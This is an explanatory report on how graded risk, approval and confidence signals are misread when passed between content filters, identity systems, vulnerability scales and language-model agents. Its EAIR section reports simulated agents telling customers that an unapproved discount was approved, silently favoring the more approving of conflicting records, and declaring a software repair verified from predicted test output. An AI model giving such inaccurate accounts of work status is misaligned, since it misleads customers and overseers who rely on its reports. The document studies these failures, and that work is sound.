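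These levels are assumptions for the example, and the real filters might grade the posts differently. Microsoft's filter might not have stopped the hospital post either, because it could take the message to be about a party and rate it safe. B misread the label and so lost a warning that A had already given it. Amazon's "Low" meant a small chance of something that might be very serious, and B had no rule for that.

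The error can go the other way if the Foundry agent is the sender. Suppose it sends posts to a children's homework site whose agent runs on Bedrock and follows Amazon's medium filter strength, which allows low-confidence content and blocks anything higher. Microsoft's filter grades an insult as low severity, and the receiving agent reads this as low confidence and lets the insult through. Amazon's filter would probably have classified the insult with high confidence and blocked it. The message from the person with thoughts of self-harm also arrives as "low", and the receiver has no self-harm category that might prompt it to alert someone.

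A sender on Google's platform may have no risk level to forward, because Google Cloud turns its adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models and returns no ratings while they are off. A receiver should not read a missing rating as "negligible".

Google doesn't update these filters for a model version it has already released, though it may change them for the next one, so the model's version can serve as part of a scale identifier. A message that included the version, the product, the category and the type of score would let a receiver distinguish Google's "medium" for severity from its "medium" for probability.

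### Turning the levels into numbers

Some software is designed to remove these differences by converting every filter's ratings to one numerical scale. *Azure Content Safety*, a page of documentation from Mozilla.ai, describes an adapter that divides Microsoft's severity level by 7 to produce a general risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for riskier text.

The arithmetic is simple, but it gives the steps between levels an equal size that an ordinal scale doesn't promise. It can also change a decision. In its sample code for the new checks, AWS blocks content that scores 0.8 or more, sends scores from 0.4 up to that point to a person, and logs anything lower. Suppose a developer applies those thresholds to the converted Microsoft levels:

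full scale: 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43, so a person reviews the text

reduced scale: the service reports 3 as 2, and 2 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.29, so the text goes through

The two cases involve the same text and the same classifier judgment, and differ only in the format of the result. Microsoft's default filter would release the text in either case. AWS doesn't present its thresholds as universal, and suggests that a financial application might block at 0.4 and a creative writing tool only at 0.8. But those thresholds are for Amazon's score, and nothing suggests that they suit a Microsoft severity level divided by seven.

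Translating numbers back into words is no safer. WSO2, which makes gateway software for controlling traffic between programs, describes Microsoft's scale in two ways. Its *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* groups the levels in pairs, with 2 and 3 as low and 4 and 5 as medium. Elsewhere WSO2 calls 1 and 2 low, 3 and 4 medium, 5 and 6 high, and 7 maximum. An administrator who wants to block medium content and above would enter 4 after reading the first page and 3 after reading the second. The first grouping fits Microsoft's own examples better, since Foundry lists as medium several texts that are at level 5 on the longer scale.

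A company could instead build its mapping from a sample of texts that both filters have graded. The sample would at least show which levels the two filters tend to give the same text.

### Testing filters on the same texts

Few studies run several commercial filters on the same material, and none appears to compare the three current services level by level. It is therefore uncertain how often a system using one service would misread another's labels in practice.

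The closest audit is *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tested five services: Google's Natural Language API, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments. The study chose services that recur across the industry, because nobody had systematically measured how widely platforms use them. It found that the services both over-moderate and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups. It did not test Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety or Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, so its results don't show how those filters perform. The results do suggest that different scales are only part of the problem, because two services could share every definition and still grade a post differently.

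*Aetheria* (2025) tests a system in which several AI agents debate whether content is harmful, using Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service as baselines. GPT-4.1 describes every image in words so that both services receive the same text. OpenAI's service returns an overall verdict, but Microsoft's returns a level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each category. The study therefore sets its own cut-point, counting a text as harmful if Microsoft's service gives it at least a 2 in any category.

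That choice is defensible but stricter than Microsoft's default, which releases low-severity content. A text scored 2 counts as caught by Microsoft's service, although the default settings would have let it through. Raising the cut-point to 4 could only reduce the number of texts the service flags, both harmful and harmless. The change would create or remove some of the disagreement between Microsoft's filter and OpenAI's, even though both classifiers' outputs stayed the same.

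## Approval status and confidence passed between language-model agents

A vendor's classifier assigns the levels in a content filter, but agents built on language models often write levels themselves. One agent reads a conversation, judges how far a request has progressed and enters a status that another agent acts on. An approval status is a graded oversight signal because its values range from a first mention to a final decision, and the receiving agent uses them to decide whether it may go ahead. Words such as "likely" similarly indicate degrees of confidence.

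*EAIR* directly tests what happens to such signals. Researchers from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame built five simulated office workflows run by language-model agents and recorded every message. In one, the agents pass along the status of a discount, and in another they choose a contract reviewer based partly on how capable each candidate claims to be.

### An 18% discount that nobody approved

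A customer wants 18% off a contract renewal. In a meeting, a finance manager says they would personally lean toward agreeing, based on the numbers. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount. It was not at the meeting and has not received a request, so the correct status is "not approved, not submitted".

Only the first agent reads the meeting transcript, and it writes a summary of the deal. Two more agents update the customer record and the sales forecast, and a fourth drafts an email to the customer. The sales agent then sends the email, edits it or holds it back, without seeing the customer record. A sixth agent speaks for the committee, but normally only if another agent asks. The work passes through the chain in two rounds.

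Ten models each ran five versions of this workflow three times, for 150 runs in total. The agents emailed the customer in 100 of those runs, and 38 of the emails misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Every model made this error, ranging from 1 of 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to 9 of 15 for DeepSeek V3.2.

| Document | Wrong about approval | Wrong about submission | Misstated how tentative the manager was |
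|---|---|---|---|
| First deal summary | 3 of 146 (2%) | 9 of 146 (6%) | 137 of 146 (94%) |
| Customer record, first round | 43 of 150 (29%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 78 of 142 (55%) |
| Forecast, first round | 38 of 150 (25%) | 15 of 149 (10%) | 79 of 145 (54%) |
| Email draft | 33 of 150 (22%) | 25 of 149 (17%) | 51 of 138 (37%) |
| Email sent | 25 of 100 (25%) | 22 of 99 (22%) | 32 of 89 (36%) |

Some emails contain both status errors, so the last row adds up to more than 38. The first summary almost always stated the decision correctly, but it usually omitted the sign that the manager was only giving a personal leaning. The decision was most often first misstated one step later, in the customer record (41 runs, compared with 15 for the second-round summary and 9 for the email draft).

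The record's status field accepts only four values, and none of them fits a case where one manager is inclined to agree but the approver has not been involved. The agent can explain this in a note, but the system rejects notes of more than 200 characters. In one run, the agent recorded the request as reviewed, although nobody had submitted it. A careful person using the same form could not have chosen a correct value either. The agent has to choose an approximate value, and the next agent sees only that value.

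In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a customer record and a deal summary that disagreed about approval status. It chose the version closer to approval 41 times and the more cautious version 9 times. It never pointed out the contradiction, although it could have. Reading a status as closer to approval than it is counts as under-reading. In 89% of runs, at least one document correctly stated that approval was missing or that nobody had submitted the request.

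### Changing the form, the rule and the deadline

In one version of the workflow, the researchers told the agents to prefer the less committal document when two conflicted. Wrong emails fell from 9 of 30 in the basic version to 5 of 30, and the agents sent 21 emails in both versions. This rule resolves conflicts in favor of caution, as does the Model Context Protocol proposal to let a session's sensitivity rise but never fall.

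Wrong emails rose to 12 of 30 runs in another version, which added four fields to the customer record, including details of the approver. The extra fields should have helped if the form was too coarse. The agents also sent the most emails in this version and consulted the approver least. The researchers suggest that agents may take a filled-in approval field to mean that someone has given approval. Differences of three or four runs in 30 could easily be chance, so neither this result nor the previous version's is firm. This result is still a reason to doubt that extra fields are enough if none of them clearly records that a decision is missing.

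Requiring the agents to ask the approver did not solve the problem either. The approver took part in 29 of 30 runs, but 7 emails were still wrong, because the approver's answer doesn't correct documents other agents have already written. Moving the end of the sales quarter from 18 days away to 120 reduced the wrong emails to 5, but partly because the agents held back 17 of the 30 emails, which left those customers without an answer.

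Across all versions, 96 runs contained a status error at some handoff, and the agents caught the error in 60 of them before it reached a customer. The sales agent caught 35 of those when deciding whether to send the email. That left 36 runs with uncaught errors, but 38 emails were wrong, so at least two errors must have first appeared in the email itself.

*EAIR* also uses agents to diagnose failures and repair the workflow. For the discount workflow, the repair agent strengthened the check before sending to stop emails from describing unfinished approval steps as finished. In 20 new runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents sent all 20 emails, and 3 were still wrong (15%, 95% confidence interval 5% to 36%). The size of the improvement is uncertain because the interval is wide and GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the ten models in the original discount runs. After repairs to the other four workflows, there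 were no target failures in 20 runs of each.

The remaining errors arose because the workflow had no single, versioned record of the decision. Sometimes an old summary overwrote a genuine approval, which led to over-reading. In one of the original runs, the committee had approved the discount, but a later summary still said "The committee has not yet been engaged." The account owner held the email and filed a second request, and the approver had to explain that it had already approved an identical one.

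### Choosing a reviewer by self-reported ability

In the contract workflow, a company needs a review of a $180,000-a-year software agreement within 12 hours. A coordinating agent chooses among a legal agent, a commercial agent and a general analyst. Each of the three first submits a bid, which includes how capable it rates itself and how quickly it can finish. One clause in the agreement allows subcontractors to process data in any country. This violates company policy, which only the legal agent can open.

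In 149 of 240 runs, the coordinator chose an agent other than the legal one, usually the analyst. The legal agent fully identified the problem in 84% of its reviews and the analyst in 35%. The coordinator had no verified record of the candidates' ability, so it had to rely on their own claims.

The agents' self-ratings only partly support the explanation that overconfident agents got the work. The researchers converted ratings of low, medium and high to 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and compared each with the agent's score when it reviewed the contract alone. The levels are only ordinal, so the results are approximate. The commercial agent overrated itself most but got only about 5% of the work. The analyst got 57%, and its self-ratings were accurate on average.

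Time probably mattered more than confidence. The researchers had the legal agent quote several days and mention a backlog, and they told the coordinator that it had missed an earlier deadline. When they relaxed the coordinator's deadline, the number of contracts that bypassed the legal agent fell from 23 of 30 to 6. Giving the coordinator a written description of each candidate's verified abilities reduced the number only to 16. A self-rating also covers the whole contract, so a reviewer can honestly report "medium" confidence overall without having access to the one document that matters.

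After the review, the coordinator summarizes it for an approving agent, using a template with no field for who did the work. The reviewer's identity and qualifications reached the approver in only 9 of 240 runs. In one run the analyst recommended signing without doing a substantive review, and the next summary described the contract as reviewed with no open risk. Later steps usually prevented the worst outcome, and only 6 runs had a missed clause, a summary without a warning and a final approval. In the repaired workflow, "reviewed" requires evidence of a legal review of that particular contract and its main topics. In 20 new runs the agents escalated every defective contract.

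### Simulated offices and a single model per run

These percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen in real companies. The researchers deliberately made the customer record too coarse for the situation and the legal agent slow. The discount runs all start from versions of the same meeting, and the contract runs all use the same contract. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether each document's wording was correct, although it had to support every judgment with a quotation.

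The signals were approval statuses and capability ratings, and no run tested two competing scales of risk. All the agents in each contract run used the same model, and *EAIR* does not describe mixing models within the discount runs. The experiments therefore show that copies of one model can misread each other when they have different roles and see different documents. Agents from different vendors might disagree more, or they might catch errors that copies of one model share.

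Other work supports the broader finding that qualifications are lost in handoffs. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, observes that individually valid exchanges can become unsafe in combination when translation or summary removes context. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) explains how doubt is lost in this way. An agent may be undecided between two answers, but the form it fills in accepts only one, and the next agent treats that answer as settled. Detailed descriptions of uncertainty can preserve the doubt, but they give later agents more text to process, as *LProp* (2026) points out.

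*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measures how often information about a firm stop, such as a missing approval that blocks an action, is lost when one agent hands work to another. A model acting as auditor found a loss in 28% of 120 handoffs in which an agent rewrote the stop as part of a plan with a deadline. The rate was the same when a summary left the unresolved approval to the next agent. The auditor found no loss when the system passed the original status directly.

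### What number does "likely" mean?

People had trouble with words for likelihood long before language models did. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

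Kent and a colleague tried to attach odds to 11 expressions, but decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify or readers could follow. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands:

| Expression | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
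| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's 65% would fall near the bottom of "probable". The bands leave a gap between 12% and 20%, so no word covers a 15% risk, much as no status suited the discount. Kent never got his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary. Some found it artificial and argued that many readers would miss the intended precision.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that 7 of 10 models turned expressions of uncertainty into numbers much as people do. But when asked to judge how sure a speaker was, the models were influenced more than people by whether the statement was true. An agent with this bias would partly replace the sender's confidence with its own opinion of the claim.

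Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of probability without context. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, they gave somewhat higher numbers than people had in older surveys. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. Kent wanted to reserve it for cases in which an analyst couldn't estimate the odds, so no number is correct under his definition.

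A gap of this size can change a decision. Suppose one agent reports that a payment is "possibly fraudulent", and a second agent must ask a person before paying if it puts the chance of fraud above 40%. If the second agent reads "possibly" as 51%, it asks. If its developer has given it a table of the probabilities people typically assign to such words, it reads "possibly" as 37% and pays without asking.

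Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, missed by an average of 27 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. When asked to explain its answers, it sometimes read "impossible" as a 50% chance, and at least once it reversed the scale and gave the word a 90% chance. For most models, giving explanations made repeated answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. The test used one wording for each type of question and only ten answers per word, so the exact averages could shift with a different prompt.

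An agent can know what a word usually means and still use it inaccurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human ratings of 115 expressions of confidence and compared them with values fitted to how often GPT-4o was right when it used each one. People take "very likely" to mean about an 85% chance, but GPT-4o's fitted value on science questions was 36%. Its value for "I think" was 71%, higher than the 68% for "almost certain". An agent that received these answers and gave the words their ordinary meanings would often trust the wrong ones.

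These values describe GPT-4o's accuracy, not how it reads the words in someone else's message. Some also look unreliable, such as the value of exactly zero for "likely", which may rest on very few uses. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Duan and colleagues found that values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others, but not well enough to justify a single table for all of them.

A sender may give no probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models became less likely to explain probabilities as the scenario became more severe. If agents do the same, receivers will have the least information about risk levels in the most severe cases, when they need it most.

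### Evidence from agents in use

*EAIR* includes one test outside its own simulations, in which its auditing agent examined 100 logs that other researchers had collected from seven multi-agent frameworks. The agent reported a problem in 29 of them. In many of these, a later agent had restated an earlier agent's uncertain claim or unfinished check as established fact. In one log, an agent repairing software explained that a library "still needed installation" and included the test output it expected to see. The planning agent mistook this prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified.

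This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the invented offices, but the logs come from benchmark tasks such as programming and mathematics, and about half are from GPT-4o. The software checks confirmed that the quotations in the auditor's reports were genuine, but not that the auditor interpreted them correctly.

None of these studies reports a public incident traced to agents reading risk levels differently. This is weak evidence that such incidents don't happen, because companies still rarely connect their agents to one another and a misreading may leave no error in either system's log.

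## Risk and assurance levels shared between identity systems

Companies' login systems already exchange graded warnings, although companies seldom connect their AI agents to one another. An employee may sign in once in the morning and stay signed in to a dozen services all day. If the laptop is then infected with malware, the company's device-monitoring system may detect it quickly while the services keep accepting the morning's login.

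The Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to pass on such news. The standards body behind it, the OpenID Foundation (2025), announced the final version in September 2025, along with two sets of events to send through it. One set covers changes to accounts. The other, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), covers changes that matter while someone is signed in, such as a revoked session or a laptop that no longer meets company policy.

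CAEP began as a proposal in a Google blog post, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) names Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint among the companies adopting the standards. Tulshibagwale co-wrote CAEP and was promoting it, so the list is better evidence of interest than of heavy use.

### How a warning travels

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out how two systems connect. The receiver reads the sender's public settings, which give the location of the sender's signing keys. It then opens a stream, a standing subscription to the sender's events, and either collects the events itself or has the sender deliver them. Each event arrives in its own signed message. The receiver checks the signature, identifies the user or device the message concerns, and applies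 its own policy. The signature confirms who sent the message and that nobody altered it, but it doesn't show what the sender means by a level such as "high".

In *Security events provider reported risk*, Okta, which sells login systems, suggests signing a user out when a partner such as the security company CrowdStrike reports a high risk level, and notifying an administrator when it reports a medium one. When the partner later reports a low level, Okta lowers the user's risk level, and the user typically regains access automatically. To find out why the level changed, an administrator has to look in the partner's system.

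### Two kinds of level in one specification

Two CAEP events carry graded levels. The assurance-level event reports how strongly someone has proved who they are, for example when a user who signed in with a password later adds a one-time code. The risk-level event reports how much danger the sender sees in a user, a device or something else. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) gives an example message for each.

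Both messages start with the same kind of envelope, which has the sender's address, a unique message number, the time of sending, the intended receiver and the person concerned. The contents of the events differ more:

| Content | Assurance-level example | Risk-level example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the level comes from | `namespace`: NIST-AAL | no such field |
| New level | `current_level`: nist-aal2 | `current_level`: LOW |
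| Old level | `previous_level`: nist-aal1 | `previous_level`: HIGH |
| Direction of change | `change_direction`: increase | no such field |
| Who set off the change | `initiating_entity`: user | left out |
| Kind of thing at risk | no such field | `principal`: USER |
| Reason | left out | `risk_reason`: PASSWORD_FOUND_IN_DATA_BREACH |
| Time of the change | `event_timestamp` | `event_timestamp` |

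The namespace identifies the scale, and every assurance-level event must include one. The level `nist-aal2` belongs to the authenticator assurance levels (AAL) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so a receiver can look up what it requires. Other permitted namespaces refer to an international standard, two internet specifications, and NIST's separate scales for checking identities and for passing logins between organizations. Two companies can also agree on their own namespace. A second example in the specification uses the namespace "Retinal Scan" and the level "hi-res-scan". A receiver outside that agreement would not know how much assurance a high-resolution scan provides, but could see that the level came from an unfamiliar scale.

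Complaints about earlier versions partly shaped this design. *Okta Feedback on CAEP Draft* called the permitted assurance levels too restrictive and asked for a way to extend them. In the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Assurance Level needs more options and detail* (2024), a contributor noted that the European Union and New Zealand define their levels differently from NIST. The contributor also asked what a receiver should do when a level changes, and the final specification leaves that to the receiver.

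The namespace "NIST-AAL" does not include a version. CAEP's references tie the name to guidelines from June 2017. If one company follows a later edition and its partner does not, their messages will look the same.

The risk-level event has no namespace. Its level must be LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, and how the sender calculates it is outside the specification's scope. The reason is recommended but optional, and it can be any text, so a receiver has no fixed list of reasons to build rules on. The OpenID Foundation's *New events to represent risk level changes* (2024), the original proposal, suggested that a sender could sort its own numerical scores into the three levels, and argued that this would help standardize how companies communicate risk. Senders do use the same three words, but each still chooses its own cut-points, as the two agents in the refund example did.

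### A breached password that lowers the risk

In the specification's own risk example, Jane Doe's level oddly falls from HIGH to LOW because her password turned up in a data breach.

Someone probably swapped the two levels by mistake. The 2024 proposal already contained the same fall from HIGH to LOW with a leaked password as the reason, even though, according to its text, a compromised password might raise a user's risk to HIGH. The specification defines the field as the reason that contributed to the change in level. That definition doesn't fit well with the other possible reading, in which the leaked password caused the earlier HIGH, which ended when Jane changed her password.

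The example is illustrative and not binding, but it is a valid message that an automatic format check would accept. A receiver that acted on the level would relax its restrictions on Jane's account, as Okta's does when a partner reports low risk, while one that acted on the reason would tighten them.

### The working group's dispute

The event was deliberately vague, and at least one member of the working group objected. On November 5, 2024, the GitHub user appbugs warned that companies might use the risk event as a "catch all". A receiver could support only that event and skip the specific ones, such as a revoked session or a changed password. The user considered the other CAEP events descriptive and this one prescriptive, and suggested leaving it out of the final specification for now.

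The event's author, appsdesh (2024), replied in *New CAEP event* that the event was in "NO WAY prescriptive". A receiver could choose not to act on a HIGH, and each organization's response would depend on its risk tolerance. appsdesh is apparently Apoorva Deshpande of Okta, whom the specification credits with defining the event.

appbugs then conceded that the event didn't tell receivers what to do, but asked why anyone needed a level that merely combined other events. If some of the causes had no event yet, the group could add one for each. appsdesh answered that risk might include matters outside the existing specifications, and that the quality of a sender's risk indicators depends on how mature the sender is. The group added the event to the specification on February 11, 2025, as *New CAEP event (2025)* records.

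appsdesh was right that the event prescribes nothing. But a company can apply its own tolerance only if it knows what it is being asked to tolerate. "Sign the user out at HIGH" is a sensible policy if HIGH means that an intruder probably has the password. It would be excessive if the sender also used HIGH for an unapproved screensaver. The person who writes the policy has to guess, or ask the sender.

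Products that receive the event partly support appbugs's worry. SailPoint's *Shared Signal Framework Receiver* offers one template that starts a review of a person's access when their risk level goes from low to medium, and another that disables their accounts when the level reaches high. Like Okta's suggested rules, both templates respond to the level, whatever the reason for it. But SailPoint also accepts two of the specific events, so the risk event hasn't replaced them there.

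### How bad is a leaked password?

Two senders, SpyCloud and Microsoft, rate the case in the specification's example differently. SpyCloud searches criminal markets for stolen logins and reports them to Okta through Shared Signals. According to SpyCloud's *Okta Identity Threat Protection*, an employee's password found in another company's data breach is low risk by default. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which monitors logins to Microsoft business accounts, always rates leaked credentials as high risk because Microsoft has found proof of the leak.

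Each choice is defensible. Many passwords in old breaches no longer work or belong to some other site, so a company that reported every one as high risk would constantly sign people out. Microsoft's levels also express how confident it is that someone else has the user's credentials, while SpyCloud's depend on where the stolen login came from. Amazon's content filter also grades confidence, but Microsoft's own content filter grades severity.

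If only Okta's two suggested rules are in force, a leaked password that SpyCloud reports as low risk triggers neither, but Okta would sign the user out if a sender using Microsoft's definitions reported the same password.

SpyCloud's own pages also differ. Its documentation describes three levels, while a product page from SpyCloud describes four:

| Where the login turned up | Documentation | Product page |
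|---|---|---|
| Another company's data breach | Low | Low |
| A phishing campaign | Medium | Medium |
| Malware on someone's computer | Medium | High |
| Stolen data that includes the company's Okta address | High | Critical |

An administrator who had read only the product page might expect Okta to sign out anyone whose login came from malware, but by default it would only notify an administrator. CAEP also has no "critical" level, so a sender with four levels must merge two of them to use the risk-level event.

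SpyCloud's customers can avoid these problems because they can choose the level for each kind of finding and also write the Okta rules to match. They have to make this mapping by hand, and a company with ten senders would need ten mappings, along with each sender's definitions. Google interviewed about 10 to 15 customers who were new to Shared Signals, and reported in the OpenID Foundation's *WG Meeting* (2025) that the customers had no way to discover what a given sender does.

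The definition of a risk level can also change. In July 2026, Entra Diff's *Unified risk signals in Microsoft Entra ID Protection* (2026), part of an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, recorded that several medium or low-confidence signals can now add up to a high level for a user. Previously, lesser alerts alone could not produce a high level, however many there were. Several weak signals together may well justify high confidence, but a partner that tuned its response to the old, rarer HIGH would now respond more often, and the level alone would not explain why.

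### No level for "don't know"

A sender sometimes has no evidence on which to base a level. Twosense, a company that continuously checks people's identity from their behavior, has no evidence while a user is away from the keyboard. In May 2026, a proposal on the OpenID Foundation (2026) mailing list described the sender's three options. It can report HIGH to be safe, which may sign out users who have only gone to lunch. It can repeat the last level, which the receiver will treat as current. Or it can send nothing, which the receiver can't distinguish from "no change".

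The proposal, which grew out of Twosense's production experience, would add UNKNOWN as a fourth value. It would forbid receivers from ranking UNKNOWN against the other three, because it means there is no assessment. Each receiver would decide whether to ignore the gap, use the previous level or ask the user to sign in again. AgentTrust avoids the same ambiguity by sending an action for review when its evaluator fails, but the sender makes that choice for all receivers.

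### Why one number for assurance was not enough

Assurance levels are older than CAEP, and at first they had no namespace either. Until 2017, NIST gave each login a single level of assurance, and a level 4 login generally deserved more trust than a level 2. Receivers could process this number easily, but it combined several unrelated things, including how carefully someone had checked the user's identity and how hard the login would be to steal.

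*Vectors of Trust* (Richer and Johansson, 2018) gives the example of a whistleblower with an anonymous account and a very strong credential. Because nobody has checked the whistleblower's name, the account gets a low assurance level, which a careless user with a weak password might also get. A newspaper's tip line would want to accept the whistleblower and refuse the careless user, but it can't tell them apart from a single number. Different groups also defined their levels differently, so one group's level 2 was not comparable to another's.

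*Vectors of Trust*, an internet standards document also known as RFC 8485, replaces the number with up to four components. P describes how carefully someone checked the user's identity, C the credential used to log in, M how the credential is managed, and A how the login system passes its statement to the receiver. One of the document's sample vectors, `P1.Cc.Ab`, has three parts under the default definitions:

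| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P1 | The user supplied their own details, which stay the same over time and may be a pseudonym |
| Cc | The user logged in with a shared secret, such as a password |
| Ab | The login system signed its statement and sent it through the user's browser |

The vector has no M component, so the sender makes no claim about how the credential is managed. A missing component has no default value, unlike a missing hint in the Model Context Protocol, which takes a cautious default. The sender may have strong evidence but leave it out to protect the user's privacy.

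Under the same definitions, a whistleblower with a hardware token could be `P1.Cf`. The tip line would accept the login based on its C value, but a bank would refuse it because of the P value.

Senders must include a trustmark with every vector, a web address that identifies the framework whose definitions apply. CAEP's agreed namespaces also identify which definitions apply, but trustmarks are stricter because a framework must have a new address when a new version changes how receivers should process its vectors. The sender must also bind the trustmark to the vector cryptographically, so nobody can swap the definitions in transit.

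Richer and Johansson warn that even digits don't have a dependable order, and that "it is dangerous to assume" 2 is always better than 1 or meets all of 1's requirements. Under the default definitions, P2 does largely include P1. But another framework might use 1 for a passport check and 2 for an employer's confirmation. A shop that needs proof of age would then be worse off with a 2 than a 1, since the employer may never have seen a birth date.

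### What the extra detail costs a receiver

The receiver now has to do more than compare two numbers. The old scale had four levels, while the default definitions allow 899 vectors even if each component appears at most once. The receiver doesn't need a rule for each vector, because it can send the login system a list of acceptable combinations in advance, but someone still has to decide what belongs on that list.

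The trustmark links to a document written for people, so ordinary software can't load the definitions from it. An engineer has to study the framework and write the rules. An AI agent might read the page itself, but it could misinterpret the prose definitions. Richer and Johansson tell receivers to reject any vector from a framework they don't know how to interpret. That prevents a silent misreading, but it can also lock out legitimate users until someone adds rules for that framework. More detailed vectors also reveal more about each user, and Richer and Johansson advise both sides to exchange only what they need.

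Using separate components doesn't make values equivalent across frameworks either. A P1 in one framework may differ greatly from a P1 in another, and the document treats comparing them as out of scope.

The idea behind *Vectors of Trust* seems to have spread further than its format. In 2017, NIST replaced its single number with separate levels for identity checks, credentials and passing logins between organizations, and CAEP's namespaces for NIST's levels reflect that split. Seven years after *Vectors of Trust* appeared, CAEP does not list it among its namespaces. Companies could still agree to use it as a custom namespace, so its absence is only weak evidence of low adoption.

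Nobody has split CAEP's risk level in the same way. If a message gave the chance that an intruder controls an account separately from the damage the intruder could do, Okta's customers could respond to each. SpyCloud and Microsoft could then disagree about the chance without confusing receivers about the damage.

### Use by AI agents

CAEP's abstract already covers "human or robotic users", and the working group discussed AI agents as soon as the specification was final. *Call notes* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) records one participant, George Fletcher, as saying that agent systems, including MCP clients and servers, should be able to use CAEP. Fletcher also asked how a company would revoke an agent's session and what harm that might do, and thought the group might need new events for agents. Another participant wanted messages to identify both the agent and the person it was working for. The distinction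 matters for risk levels because an agent's strange behaviour may not be a reason to distrust its owner. The `principal` field has values for users, devices and groups, among others, but not for agents.

There is little public evidence of such use in 2026. In a design sketch on the developer site DZone, an agent's software sends a warning after the agent reads invoices in bulk. The sketch defines custom events for an imaginary company because standard CAEP has none for an agent's unusual behavior. Microsoft has a preview feature that detects risks in AI agents with their own Entra identities, but its documentation doesn't describe sending those findings to other companies as CAEP events.

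The 2026 interoperability profile, which is meant to make products compatible, also leaves out the graded events. It covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and device compliance, none of which needs a shared scale of risk, so a product could meet the whole draft without ever having exchanged a risk level with another company's system. The profile is still a draft, and in September 2026 the working group agreed to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

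## Severity scales for software flaws and system logs

An AI agent that patches software or monitors a company's servers has to read severity levels from scales much older than CAEP. Security teams have rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) since 2005, and programs have graded their log messages for even longer. In both fields, people translate levels between scales every day, and some of the results are public.

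### How CVSS produces a level

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, called metrics, about how an attacker could use the flaw and what damage would follow, rather than picking a severity level directly. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0.0 to 10.0, and fixed cut-points divide the scores into named severity levels.

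Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Four describe the attack: where the attacker has to be, how much the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether someone else has to act, such as by clicking a link. Three grade the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, Scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

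The formula in version 2 is short enough to work by hand. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily attack a web server without logging in, read and alter some of its files, and shut it down completely:

exploitability = 20 × 1.0 (from the internet) × 0.71 (easy) × 0.704 (no login) ≈ 10.0

impact = 10.41 × (1 − (1 − 0.275) × (1 − 0.275) × (1 − 0.660)) ≈ 8.55

base score = (0.6 × 8.55 + 0.4 × 10.0 − 1.5) × 1.176 ≈ 9.0

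*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that version 3 uses different weights and adds the two parts directly instead of mixing them 60 to 40. The same flaw scores 8.6 in version 3.1 when rated with the closest matching answers.

### "High" in version 2 and version 3

| Base score | Word in version 2 | Word in versions 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | low | none |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | low | low |
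| 4.0 to 6.9 | medium | medium |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | high | high |
| 9.0 to 10.0 | high | critical |

A score of 9.5 is therefore "high" in version 2 and "critical" in version 3. An agent that wakes an engineer only for "critical" flaws would never wake anyone for a flaw with a version 2 label.

The receiver needs to know which version a score comes from to interpret the number as well as the word. If it applied the newer words to the web server's older score of 9.0, it would call the flaw "critical", but an assessor who scored the flaw afresh under version 3.1 would get 8.6, which is "high".

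Changes of more than one severity level between versions 2 and 3 are probably rare, though a one-level change can still determine whether a person sees the flaw. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) estimated version 3 categories for flaws that had only a version 2 score, and none went from low to critical or from high to low.

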